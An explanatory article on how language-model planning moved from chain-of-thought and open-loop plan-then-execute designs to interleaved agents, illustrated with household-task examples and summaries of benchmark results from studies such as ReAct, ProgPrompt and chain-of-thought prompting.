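# Chain-of-thought, plan-then-execute and interleaved agents: how language-model planning changed, and why

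## What are chain-of-thought, plan-then-execute and interleaved agents?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a passage (the prompt), adds a likely next word or word fragment, and repeats. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a cabinet or look up a date by itself. For a model to carry out a multi-step task, an engineer has to decide what text it should produce, in what order, and which other program will act on that text.

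Three arrangements recur in the research since 2020. In chain of thought, the model writes intermediate reasoning steps before its answer, without receiving new information in between. In plan-then-execute, the model writes the whole plan before the first action, and a program or robot then carries it out. Some versions allow replanning, where the model writes a new plan once execution has shown the old one to be wrong or incomplete. An interleaved agent alternates reasoning, actions and observations. An observation is what the environment or a tool returns after an action, usually as text, and each one can change the next step.

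Much of the early work on planning with language models, from 2020 to 2022, relied on written reasoning or complete plans. Interleaving later became the usual choice. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as the standard control loop for models that use tools through prompting alone, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) presents alternating between deliberation and tool use as a design principle of that model family.

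Many of the well-known experiments used a frozen model, meaning a pretrained model that the researchers steer only through its prompt, without further training. They usually do this with few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples at the top of the prompt. The model tends to imitate the form of these examples as it continues the text. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) used eight arithmetic problems with the reasoning written out. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel et al., 2022) obtained whole household plans after showing the model a single task with its plan. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022), which made interleaving popular, used between one and six examples.

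So one frozen model can serve all three designs, and editing the examples in its prompt can be enough to switch between them. To make their comparison prompts, Yao and colleagues removed the actions and observations from an interleaved example to get a chain of thought, and removed the reasoning to get an agent that only acts.

### One household task, three ways

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a text-based household in which an agent types commands such as "open fridge 1", reads a line about the result, and has to find, wash, heat, cool or place everyday objects. Suppose an ALFWorld-style task is to put a clean mug on the desk. The mug is on the countertop, but the task description doesn't include its location.

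A chain of thought for this task might run as follows.

> The goal is a clean mug on the desk. The mug may be dirty, so it needs washing in a sink first. People usually keep mugs in a cabinet. So the answer is to take the mug from the cabinet, wash it in the sink, and put it on the desk.

The reasoning is sensible and the order is right, but the location is wrong. The model cannot detect the error because every fact in the passage comes from the prompt or the model's training. The model has also only produced an answer and has not run any commands.

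A plan-then-execute system would have the model write commands instead, all of them at once:

1. go to cabinet 1
2. open cabinet 1
3. take mug 1 from cabinet 1
4. go to sinkbasin 1
5. clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1
6. go to desk 1
7. put mug 1 on desk 1

A program then runs the list from top to bottom. Step 3 fails because the cabinet holds no mug, which a reader could not tell from the plan alone. ALFWorld responds "Nothing happens", as it does to any failed command. If the system cannot replan, it runs the remaining steps anyway, so the agent walks to the sink empty-handed, fails to wash the mug, and finishes at an empty desk.

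The interleaved agent begins with the same guess.

| Step | Text from the model | Text from the environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thought: I need to find a mug, wash it, then put it on the desk. Mugs are often in cabinets, so I will start with cabinet 1. | (none) |
| 2 | go to cabinet 1 | The cabinet 1 is closed. |
| 3 | open cabinet 1 | You open the cabinet 1. In it, you see a plate 1. |
| 4 | Thought: No mug here. The countertop is the next likely place. | (none) |
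| 5 | go to countertop 1 | On the countertop 1, you see a bread 1, a knife 1, and a mug 1. |
| 6 | take mug 1 from countertop 1 | You pick up the mug 1 from the countertop 1. |
| 7 | go to sinkbasin 1 | On the sinkbasin 1, you see a spoon 1. |
| 8 | clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1 | You clean the mug 1 using the sinkbasin 1. |
| 9 | go to desk 1 | On the desk 1, you see a book 1. |
| 10 | put mug 1 on desk 1 | You put the mug 1 on the desk 1. |

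A full record of thoughts, actions and observations in order is called a trajectory. The first two commands match the plan, but the trajectory departs from it at step 4, after the text about the plate has entered the prompt. The thoughts get no observation because they change nothing in the kitchen, but they add text that the model then conditions on.

Even here the model only writes text. It can request an action, such as a search or a calculation, by writing a tool call, and a surrounding program, often called a harness, carries it out. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes the cycle for robots. On each turn the harness assembles the context, the model names a tool, and the harness runs it and appends the result. The task ends when the model responds without a tool call. The paper's system allows exactly one call per turn because physical actions have consequences that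 are hard to predict.

The tools can also be software. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Yao and colleagues gave their model the question without the passages, plus a few commands for searching Wikipedia. One of their worked examples asks whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after. The command search[Milhouse] returns the opening of the article, which does not contain the answer, so the next command is lookup[named after], which returns a sentence about Richard Nixon.

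In another of their examples, the question is which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*. A plan written in advance (search for one, search for the other, compare the dates) would work as well as interleaving here as long as both searches succeed, because neither search depends on the other's result. Interleaving matters to the extent that the right next action depends on something the model has not yet read.

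### What each design can condition on

The difference has a short formal statement. Write o_1 for the task description together with anything the agent receives at the start, a_t for the action at step t, and o_2, o_3 and so on for the observations that follow. A plan-then-execute system picks every action from the starting information:

a_1, a_2, …, a_n = plan(o_1)

An interleaved agent picks one action at a time from a context c_t that holds every earlier action and observation:

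a_t ~ π(a_t | c_t), where c_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, o_t)

Here π is the policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. The notation follows *ReAct*. Engineers call the first arrangement open loop, meaning that the system chooses its next action without using the results of earlier ones, and the second closed loop, meaning that it does use them. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and gives HuggingGPT (2023) as an example of an open-loop system. In HuggingGPT, a language model plans a full sequence of calls to other AI models from the user's initial request.

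A language model writes a plan word by word, so step 5 depends on the text of steps 1 to 4, but not on the results of carrying them out. In the mug plan, "clean mug 1" follows "take mug 1" whether or not the agent manages to pick up the mug. The earlier steps therefore add no information about the kitchen beyond what was in o_1.

In one of Yao and colleagues' household examples, the kitchen has 29 places where an object might be. If a mug were equally likely to be in any of them, a plan that names one place would succeed about 3% of the time, while an agent that checks places one by one until it finds the mug would need 15 visits on average. Real mugs are not spread evenly, so a model's knowledge of kitchens improves the odds a good deal, but a fixed plan that names one place still cannot succeed more often than its guess is right.

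An open-loop plan could try every location, but going to all 29 places and trying to pick up a mug at each would take 58 commands before any washing, and Shridhar and colleagues ended their training games after 50. The plan would also have to guess whether the object is labelled "mug 1" or "mug 2". A failed command does no harm in ALFWorld, but grabbing blindly in a physical kitchen could cause damage. The survey *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025) likewise describes full decomposition at the outset as suited to fully observable environments, where nothing relevant is hidden at the start.

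In the closed loop, c_t grows with each step, but a model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. A few-shot prompt takes up part of the window before the task begins. Yao and colleagues note that complex tasks with many possible actions need more demonstrations, which can easily exceed the input limit. In the MiniMax-M2 models, the whole output of each turn, including reasoning, goes into the context for the next, so long deliberation also uses up space. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* that context length also limits planning when a task breaks into dozens of sub-tasks, and that the model can lose track of what it planned.

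### Reasoning, planning and feedback are separate properties

Language-model planning methods differ in whether the model writes out its reasoning, whether it writes a complete plan before acting, and whether it receives results before choosing its next action. These distinctions are separate, but the literature often conflates them. The 2024 survey by Huang and colleagues divides methods into "decomposition-first" and "interleaved", and puts chain of thought in the interleaved group with ReAct because both reveal only one or two sub-tasks at a time. *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (2025) groups them the same way. This grouping is defensible as a description of how the text unfolds, but the 2024 survey also credits interleaved methods with adjusting to feedback from the environment, which a chain of thought doesn't receive.

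*Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) merges a different pair. It calls systems "reasoning-based" if they fix all their actions in advance and "acting-based" if they respond to results, although ReAct, which it treats as the foundational acting-based method, also writes reasoning.

Existing systems cover nearly every combination. Shridhar and colleagues' agent, BUTLER, was already closed loop in 2020, two years before ReAct. At each step it takes in the goal, the first and latest observations and a memory of earlier steps, then outputs a command, without writing any reasoning. The household planners that Huang, Abbeel and colleagues tested in 2022 turn a task name such as "make breakfast" into a list of steps, with neither written reasoning nor observations. A refined version generates one step and replaces it with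 the nearest command from a list of allowed ones before generating the next. The list contains no information about the current state of the household, so the planner still receives no observations.

One chain-of-thought example from 2022 combines reasoning with a full plan. A user asks a robot for something that isn't a fruit. The text explains that an energy bar isn't a fruit, then lists every step: find the bar, pick it up, find the user and hand it over. By contrast, the prompt in *DeReAct* (2026) requires exactly one thought and one action per response and forbids planning several steps ahead.

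| Example | Written reasoning? | Complete plan before acting? | Results before the next action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer to a question | no | no | no |
| Chain of thought | yes | no | no |
| Household planners, Huang and colleagues (2022) | no | yes | no |
| Energy-bar example, Wei and colleagues (2022) | yes | yes | no |
| BUTLER, Shridhar and colleagues | no | no | yes |
| Rule-based expert in ALFWorld | no | yes, as sub-goals | yes |
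| Prompt in *DeReAct* | yes | no | yes |
| ReAct's household examples, Yao and colleagues | yes | in outline | yes |
| Planner that reflects on failures and rewrites its plan | yes | yes | at each revision |

The rule-based expert is a hand-written program that Shridhar and colleagues used to train BUTLER. It splits a task into a fixed series of sub-goals and then pursues them in a closed loop, so a system that plans at the start can still respond to what happens next. ReAct's household examples don't fit neatly in the middle column, because their opening thought outlines the whole task (find a lettuce, clean it, put it on the dining table) but leaves open where to look, which the agent cannot know in advance.

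Open and closed loop are also matters of degree, which the last column doesn't show. BUTLER is closed loop at the level of commands, but in the simulated 3D version of the household, a path-finding program turns "go to" into a series of small movements and runs them open loop. A planner that rewrites its plan after a failure gets feedback far less often than an agent that reads a result after every command.

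## How did language models first write plans without seeing the world?

The earliest experiments were fully open loop and gave the model very little starting information (o_1). A 2020 study provided a one-sentence instruction, and a 2022 study provided only the name of a task.

### Planning as translation

In *Visually-Grounded Planning without Vision*, Jansen (2020) treated planning as translating an English instruction into a list of commands. The instructions came from ALFRED, the benchmark behind ALFWorld's household tasks, in which a virtual robot does chores in one of 120 simulated homes. At the time, the best systems completed fewer than 5% of ALFRED tasks in homes they had not trained on. Those systems had to interpret camera images and control the robot as well as plan. Jansen studied only the planning, without images.

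ALFRED contains 6,574 reference command sequences, each with three instructions from crowd workers. A command combines one of eight actions (go to, pick up, put, cool, heat, clean, slice, toggle) with up to two arguments, usually an object and a place to put it. The sequences run from 3 to 20 commands and average 7.5.

Jansen fine-tuned a 325-million-parameter version of GPT-2 by continuing its training on examples of the new task. Each example was one string of text containing the instruction, a separator and the commands, in that order. At test time the model received an instruction and the separator, and wrote commands until it produced an end marker.

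A plan counted as right only if every command matched the reference plan in the same position. Under strict scoring, the words had to match exactly, and GPT-2 got 22% of unseen cases right. Permissive scoring accepted "lamp" for "desk lamp", since the instruction often doesn't specify which one the home contains, which raised GPT-2's score to 26%. An older kind of network without GPT-2's pretraining reached 24% under permissive scoring, so most of this ability probably came from ALFRED's training examples rather than general knowledge of households.

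GPT-2 chose the right action for a given position 91% of the time. It did worse on the arguments, which are the things or places the action involves, getting 74% of first arguments and 65% of second arguments right under permissive scoring.

### What one observation was worth

The first command in an ALFRED plan normally sends the robot to the first object it needs. If the task is to slice and heat a potato that is on the countertop, the plan should start with the countertop, but nothing in the instruction indicates where the potato is. When GPT-2 was given the starting location, its score rose from 26% to 58%.

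Jansen describes this condition both as giving the model the location and as leaving the first command out of the comparison. If the second description is right, GPT-2 got everything after the first command right in 58.2% of cases and the whole plan right in 26.1%. So even when the rest of the plan was correct, its blind guess at the first location was right less than half the time (26.1 / 58.2).

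Giving the model its starting location did not prevent errors in later steps. Jansen examined 100 faulty plans from the version that had this information, and 45% still named a wrong location somewhere. Only 4% named a wrong object, probably because the instruction usually mentions the objects, while most of the locations are specific to the home. The starting location helps a lot when the next command depends on it, but it doesn't show where the second object is.

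Jansen suggested that adding object locations could repair nearly half of the faulty plans. That is probably optimistic because the error categories overlap, so a plan with a wrong location may also lack a step. Some of the "errors" may also have been harmless. In 15% of the faulty plans, GPT-2 left used cutlery in a different place from the reference plan, often in the fridge or microwave, a pattern it learned from the training data. In another 17%, the instruction didn't match the reference plan.

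Matching a reference is also different from completing a task. Liu, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, ran plans from a similar blind GPT-2 in a picture-based version of ALFWorld. It succeeded on 35% of tasks like those in training and 22% of less familiar ones. A model of the same size that received an image after each action reached 55% and 28%. Liu and colleagues adjusted these rates because more than a quarter of the tasks were impossible to complete. The gain was much larger on familiar tasks, so an observation helps to the extent that the model can use it well.

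### A simulator in which steps name objects, not places

The 2022 study used a different environment, *VirtualHome*. To create its programs, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to describe household activities and then turn the descriptions into programs for a robot, using an interface based on the children's coding tool Scratch. The program for watching television is to walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit and watch. The collection has 2,821 programs, averaging 11.6 steps each.

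The workers wrote these programs without a specific home in front of them. Puig and colleagues had raters check 100 programs, and the raters judged 64% complete, 28% missing a minor step and 8% missing a crucial one.

In VirtualHome, a planner can avoid the location errors that were so common in Jansen's study, even though it cannot see the home. A step such as "walk to television" names an object, and the simulator, which has full access to the 3D scene, locates it. The original version even adds missing objects that a program mentions. The plan must still use commands the simulator accepts and put them in a workable order, for example by opening the fridge before taking out the milk.

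### Mapping free text to allowed actions

Huang and colleagues (January 2022) used frozen models, mainly GPT-3 and Codex, a related OpenAI model trained on code. They drew 88 test tasks at random from the 292 in VirtualHome's collection and kept the other 204 as a source of worked examples.

The simplest version of their method puts one example task and its plan in the prompt, adds the name of the new task, and lets the model write the whole plan. The plans read well, but VirtualHome often can't run them. A step like "microwave the chocolate milk" fails because "microwave" is not one of the simulator's verbs. Their full method therefore builds the plan one step at a time:

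1. Find the example task whose name is most similar to the new one, and put it in the prompt with its plan. For "Apply lotion", the closest example was "Shave".
2. Have the planning model write several candidates for the next step, up to ten in their tests.
3. Compare each candidate with all 47,522 actions that the simulator allows, using a second, smaller language model that turns phrases into vectors.
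4. Append the highest-scoring allowed action to the prompt, in place of the model's own wording.
5. Repeat until more than half of the candidates are empty, the best score falls below a threshold, or the plan reaches its maximum length.

The score for an allowed action a_e is

score(a_e) = max over â of [ C(f(â), f(a_e)) + β · P(â) ]

â is a candidate phrase, and f is the function that turns a phrase into a vector. C is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two phrases have similar meanings. P(â) is the average log probability that the planning model assigned to the tokens (words or word fragments) in the phrase. It is never positive, and it is closer to zero for more likely phrases. Huang and colleagues set the weight β to 0.3.

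Take the task "Go to sleep", with "walk to bedroom" and "walk to bed" already in the plan. Suppose the model writes two candidates, "get in bed" with P = −0.5 and "turn down the covers" with P = −0.3. The closest allowed action to the first is "lie on bed", with a similarity of, say, 0.80, and the closest to the second is "pull sheets", at 0.55. The scores are then

- lie on bed: 0.80 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.65
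- pull sheets: 0.55 + 0.3 × (−0.3) = 0.46

The method selects "lie on bed" even though the model gave the other phrase a higher probability. The numbers and the second candidate are illustrative, but "lie on bed" is the third step of the plan that the method actually produced. Huang and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and at 0.8 this plan would have stopped before the agent lay down.

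### Executability against correctness

Huang and colleagues measured whether plans were executable and correct. A plan was executable if VirtualHome could parse it and run it without breaking a rule, and they averaged the results over the 88 tasks and 7 simulated homes. To measure correctness, they asked ten annotators per model to judge, yes or no, whether each plan could complete its task "in any reasonable scenario".

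| Source of the plans | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B, raw | 39.4% | 29.3% |
| Codex 12B, raw | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| Codex 12B, translated | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-3 175B, raw | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3 175B, translated | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Human-written programs | 100% | 70.1% |

Neither column is very informative on its own. GPT-2's plans ran more often than raw GPT-3's mainly because GPT-2 tended to ignore the task and repeat the example. Puig and colleagues had already pointed out that an empty program always runs. Raw GPT-3 wrote sensible instructions for a person, but the simulator could carry out almost none of them.

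Translation made GPT-3's plans about nine times as likely to run but lowered their correctness by 12 percentage points. Huang and colleagues give two main reasons for the drop. Some phrases, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", combine several actions and match no single action in VirtualHome's list. Other plans ended too early, partly because VirtualHome lacks some of the necessary actions. The translated plan for washing dirty dishes stops after the agent picks up a plate, while the human-written one continues for 26 steps.

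The sample plans also fail in a stranger way. The translated plan for picking up toys is to find a toy, turn to it, point at it and wash it. The plan for putting on shoes follows the same pattern, ending with washing the shoes. Each step is legal, and the model probably copied the sequence from the retrieved example.

I would not put much weight on the exact correctness figures, because the standard errors across annotators are between 5 and 9 points. GPT-3's apparent lead over the human programs (77.9% against 70.1%) is therefore weak evidence that its plans were better. The comparison also favours GPT-3, which could write anything, while the people writing programs were limited to a fixed set of blocks. The drop after translation is about as large as the uncertainty, but it appears for both GPT-3 and Codex, so it is more likely to be real.

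A stricter measure counts a plan only if it runs and at least 70% of annotators call it correct. Human-written plans scored 66%, and every language model scored well below that.

### Step by step, but without results

Huang and colleagues then removed each part of the method in turn. The figures are executability.

| Version | GPT-3 175B | Codex 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.1% | 78.6% |
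| Without mapping steps to allowed actions | 36.0% | 31.5% |
| With a fixed example instead of a similar one | 60.8% | 50.9% |
| With mapping only after the whole plan is finished | 40.1% | 55.2% |

The last row shows that it helps to correct each step before the model writes the next one. If correction happens only at the end, later steps build on phrases that the simulator never accepted, and the errors accumulate.

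Even with this step-by-step correction, the planner is still open loop, because no action runs until the plan is complete. The prompt for the next step would be the same whether "open fridge" was going to succeed or fail.

The planner also had no information about the home at the start. Huang and colleagues note that their plans can refer to only one object of each kind, which rules out tasks such as stacking two plates next to a cup. Later in 2022, Gramopadhye and Szafir's *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* added the objects in the home and their positions to the same method. This gave the planner a better initial observation, o_1, but it was still open loop. With GPT-2 as the planner, the share of steps that ran before a failure rose from 16% to 51%. This measure counts steps rather than whole plans, so the figures aren't comparable with those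 in the tables above.

Some recent tests also have models plan without seeing the results of their actions. In the action-sequencing test in *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026), a model receives VirtualHome's initial state and writes the full sequence of actions. The paper's method raised the success rate of one 7-billion-parameter model from 14% to 33%, and of another from 32% to 36%. *CausGround* (2026) compares planning once with replanning during the task on the household benchmark RoboCasa. Replanning raised the success rate of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 28% to 58%, but that of the 9-billion-parameter version only from 31% to 37%. As in Liu and colleagues' results, the benefit of new observations varies a lot with the model's ability to use them.

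### Plans written as programs

Two systems from September 2022 had the model write its plan as Python-like code. The model still wrote the whole plan in advance, but the code could include conditions that checked the state of the world as the program ran.

In *ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022), the prompt looks like the top of a Python file. It imports the available actions, lists the objects in the home and shows a few example plans. The generated plan contains assertions, which check that a condition holds, and recovery steps to run if it doesn't. Before the step that grabs the salmon, for instance, the program checks that the agent is close to it and, if not, runs "find salmon". In VirtualHome, a language model answers each check from a description of the relevant objects. So a model does receive information about the state of the home during execution, but only to answer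 yes-or-no questions already in the plan.

Singh and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, with five runs each. With GPT-3, their method completed 34% of attempts and Huang and colleagues' method completed none. Singh and colleagues' prompt also listed the objects, but a version that gave the same kind of information in ordinary English instead of code completed none either. Removing the run-time checks lowered success from 34% to 28%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. The checks helped more when the prompt had no explanatory comments, raising success from 18% to 30%.

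In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had the model write programs using ordinary programming constructs and functions that detect objects. Asked to move right until it sees an apple, the robot runs a loop that calls the detector and moves a little each time. The program can react to the apple's position many times without calling the language model again. In simulated tabletop tasks with new objects and instructions, the code-writing method completed 80% of the multi-step tasks, compared with 64% for a planner that wrote in plain language. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the run-time checks, because code also makes it easier to specify exact positions and repeat operations.

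In the earlier notation, these programs can use o_2, o_3 and so on, but the model has to decide from o_1 which observations will matter and how to respond to them. Singh and colleagues found plans that located an object inside a cabinet but had no step for opening it. They also left the assertions out of their physical robot tests because they could not track the state of the scene reliably enough to check them. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes later robot systems, including ALRM and RACAS, that keep generating code while they monitor its execution, so the model can write a new program when the old one doesn't cover the situation.

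## What did chain-of-thought prompting add, and what could it not do?

Jansen and, later, Huang and colleagues had models write steps for a simulated robot. Other researchers had models write steps to use in reaching an answer. Wei and colleagues trace this second idea to a 2017 method for maths word problems, but it became important once large models could write fluent text yet still failed at arithmetic.

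### Scratchpads

In 2021 a large language model could often write a working program yet fail to predict its output, and GPT-3 struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed these failures partly to the transformer, the type of network behind these models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation before each token, however hard the problem is. In 29 + 57, for example, the first digit of the answer depends on the carry from adding the last digits, so a model that answers directly has to work out the carry before writing anything.

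The remedy in "Show Your Work" was to train models to write out the intermediate steps before the answer, in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the training text adds 9 and 7, records a 6 and a carry of 1, then adds 2, 5 and the carry to get 8 before giving 86. Each line requires one small sum, and later lines can use earlier results.

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models on sums of up to 8 digits and tested them on sums of 9 and 10 digits. Models without a scratchpad for intermediate steps failed completely on the longer sums, while the performance of models with one improved steadily with model size. The gain seems to come from writing the steps while answering rather than from the richer training text, because models trained with scratchpads and then retrained to answer directly showed no significant benefit.

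Scratchpads needed a lot of training data. On real Python programs, with only 374 training tasks, models that predicted the output directly solved 10% of test tasks and scratchpad models solved 5%. After Nye and colleagues added 17,000 programs written by a model, scratchpad models solved 17% and direct models solved 5%.

### Steps from a handful of examples

Wei and colleagues found that a large model will write out its steps without further training if the examples in its prompt include steps. Here is one of their examples, slightly reworded, next to the ordinary few-shot version.

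| Part of the example | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans holding 3 each. How many does he have now? |
| Ordinary answer | The answer is 11. |
| Chain-of-thought answer | Roger had 5 balls to begin with. Two cans of 3 make 6 more. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |

The next question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After the ordinary example, the model answers 27. After the chain-of-thought example, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. Once the model has written the 3, it can use it like any other part of the prompt, and only one addition remains. If x is the question, z the written steps and y the answer, direct answering draws y from P(y | x). Chain of thought draws z from P(z | x) and then y from P(y | x, z). Predicting y is usually easier given z, if z is right.

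Wei and colleagues tested other explanations with LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. Chain of thought raised its score from 6.5% to 14.3%. When a row of dots replaced the reasoning in the examples, which gives the model more computation but no content, LaMDA scored 6.4%. When the reasoning came after the answer, it scored 6.1%, so the steps have to come first. The dots don't entirely rule out Nye and colleagues' point about computation, because nobody had trained LaMDA to use them.

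### Results on GSM8K

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, averaging 47 words. Wei and colleagues used the same eight handwritten examples for four of their five maths benchmarks. The figures below are percentages of GSM8K problems solved. The GPT-3 sizes are estimates.

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary examples | Chain-of-thought examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
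| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The largest version of PaLM, another Google model, narrowly beat the previous best score of 55%. That score came from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on thousands of problems and paired with a second model that checked its answers.

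Small models did slightly worse with chain of thought because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a benefit at around 100 billion parameters, but in their own results the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score and the much larger LaMDA gained less. Size clearly matters, but so does something else, probably training. Asked how many 6-inch pieces a 4-foot wire yields, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest PaLM first converted 4 feet to 48 inches and answered 8.

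Chain-of-thought prompting was fairly robust to who wrote the examples. Two other co-authors wrote their own reasoning for the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% with their versions. Some tasks were more sensitive to the writer. Two co-authors failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

### "Let's think step by step"

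Chain-of-thought prompting can also work without worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model wrote out its reasoning. They then sent the question and the reasoning back to the model with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get an answer that a program could check. With a version of GPT-3, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, compared with 48.7% for eight worked examples. On MultiArith, a set of easier multi-step problems, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

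The wording of the added sentence strongly affected accuracy. On MultiArith, "Let's think" scored 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as adding nothing. "First," scored 77.3%. Kojima and colleagues took "First," from a robot-planning prompt, where it introduces a list of actions, so a cue for planning and a cue for reasoning had nearly the same effect.

### Voting over several chains

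A single chain commits the model to whatever it writes. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two gaps that scratchpads leave open: nothing checks the move from one step to the next, and the model keeps no alternatives to fall back on. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, addressed the second by sampling many chains for the same question and taking a majority vote on the final answers:

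chosen answer = the a that maximises Σ 1(a_i = a)

Here a_i is the answer from chain i, and 1(…) equals 1 when the two match. The method works if correct chains tend to agree while faulty ones go wrong in different ways. With 40 chains, PaLM's GSM8K score rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, but this required generating 40 times as much text. The vote also only works where answers come from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. It doesn't suit household plans, for example, because two plans can both be right without matching word for word.

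### Splitting a problem before solving it

Two further methods separate planning from solving, although both the plan and its execution are still text.

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first ask the model to break a problem into simpler questions. A program then sends these to the model in order, each with the earlier questions and answers attached. In their maths example, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the task is to find the total. The simpler questions are how many apples Anna has (7) and how many they have together (12).

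Least-to-most prompting helped most when the test problems were longer than the examples. A GPT-3 model was shown examples with two and three words, then asked to join the last letters of 12 words. It got 31.8% right with chain of thought and 74.0% with least-to-most prompting. On SCAN, which involves translating commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, chain of thought got 16.2% and least-to-most got 99.7%. SCAN resembles Jansen's household task, but a SCAN command fully determines the actions, whereas the ALFRED instructions in Jansen's task left out where things were.

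Least-to-most prompting raised overall accuracy on GSM8K only slightly, from 60.9% to 62.4%. It helped more on problems that need at least five steps, where accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2%, but did slightly worse on two-step problems. Zhou and colleagues had the model split and solve each problem in a single response. They also report that when a person wrote the breakdown, the model could solve almost every problem it had failed, so the main difficulty was finding a good breakdown.

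Least-to-most prompting resembles a closed loop because it sends each answer back to the model. But the model receives only its own text, which can contain errors and adds no information from outside. Zhou and colleagues describe prompting in general as one-way communication and suggest moving towards conversations in which the model gets immediate feedback.

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, May 2023) replaced Kojima and colleagues' sentence with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", followed by an instruction to carry out the plan step by step. The model writes the plan and the solution in one response. A longer version, PS+, also tells it to extract the relevant variables and take care with intermediate calculations.

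Wang and colleagues started with a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, of which a newer GPT-3 model got 46 wrong when prompted with "Let's think step by step". They sorted the failures into calculation errors, missing steps and misunderstandings of the problem. The table shows the number of each in the same 100 problems, with accuracy on the full benchmarks in the last two columns.

| Prompt | Calculation | Missing step | Misunderstanding | GSM8K | Average of six maths benchmarks |
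|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 7 | 12 | 27 | 56.4% | 70.4% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 7 | 10 | 26 | 58.2% | 72.9% |
| PS+ | 5 | 7 | 27 | 59.3% | 76.7% |

The evidence that planning itself helped is modest. The basic version's gain on GSM8K is about 24 problems out of 1,319, or 1.8 points, not much more than the chance variation in a single score (roughly 1.4 points). PS+ did better, but it adds more than a plan, and on at least two benchmarks its reported score is the best of several wordings that Wang and colleagues tried on the test problems. The other benchmarks all showed gains too, so the effect is probably real. Misunderstandings, the largest group of errors, hardly changed. If the model misreads the problem, it makes a plan for the wrong problem.

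### Why one pass was enough, and when it isn't

As in a plan written in advance, each step of a chain of thought depends only on the earlier steps and on o_1, everything the model receives at the start. For a grade-school maths problem, o_1 determines the answer. The model may reason badly, but it never needs to look up a missing fact, so it would gain nothing by stopping to act. Even a calculator only works out what the problem already implies. When Wei and colleagues ran the equations in PaLM's chains through a calculator afterwards, its GSM8K score rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%. Most of the benchmarks that made these methods well known are of this kind, including the letter-joining task and one that asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips.

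Other questions depend on a fact that the prompt leaves out. One of Wei and colleagues' examples asks whether a pear would sink in water. The chain gives a pear's density as about 0.6 g/cm³, less than water's, and concludes that the pear would float. The question doesn't include that density, so the model has to recall it, and the next step uses the recalled figure exactly as it would use one from the question. If the model had recalled 1.1 g/cm³ instead, the same logic would have led to the opposite answer, and nothing in the text would have marked the number as a guess.

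Neither a longer chain nor a majority vote over many chains removes this problem. If most of 40 chains end with the mug in a cabinet, the vote selects the cabinet. Like the fixed plan for the same task, it can't succeed more often than that guess is right. For pears and other common knowledge, the guess is usually right because the training data contain the fact.

Results were accordingly mixed on commonsense questions, where a model has to recall facts as well as combine them. Chain of thought raised PaLM's score on StrategyQA, the source of the pear question, from 68.6% to 77.8%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, PaLM gained less than two points and GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5%. Some CommonsenseQA questions need little reasoning, so poor recall isn't the only possible cause of these weaker results. Yao and colleagues later directly measured how often chains of thought invent facts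 when answering HotpotQA questions.

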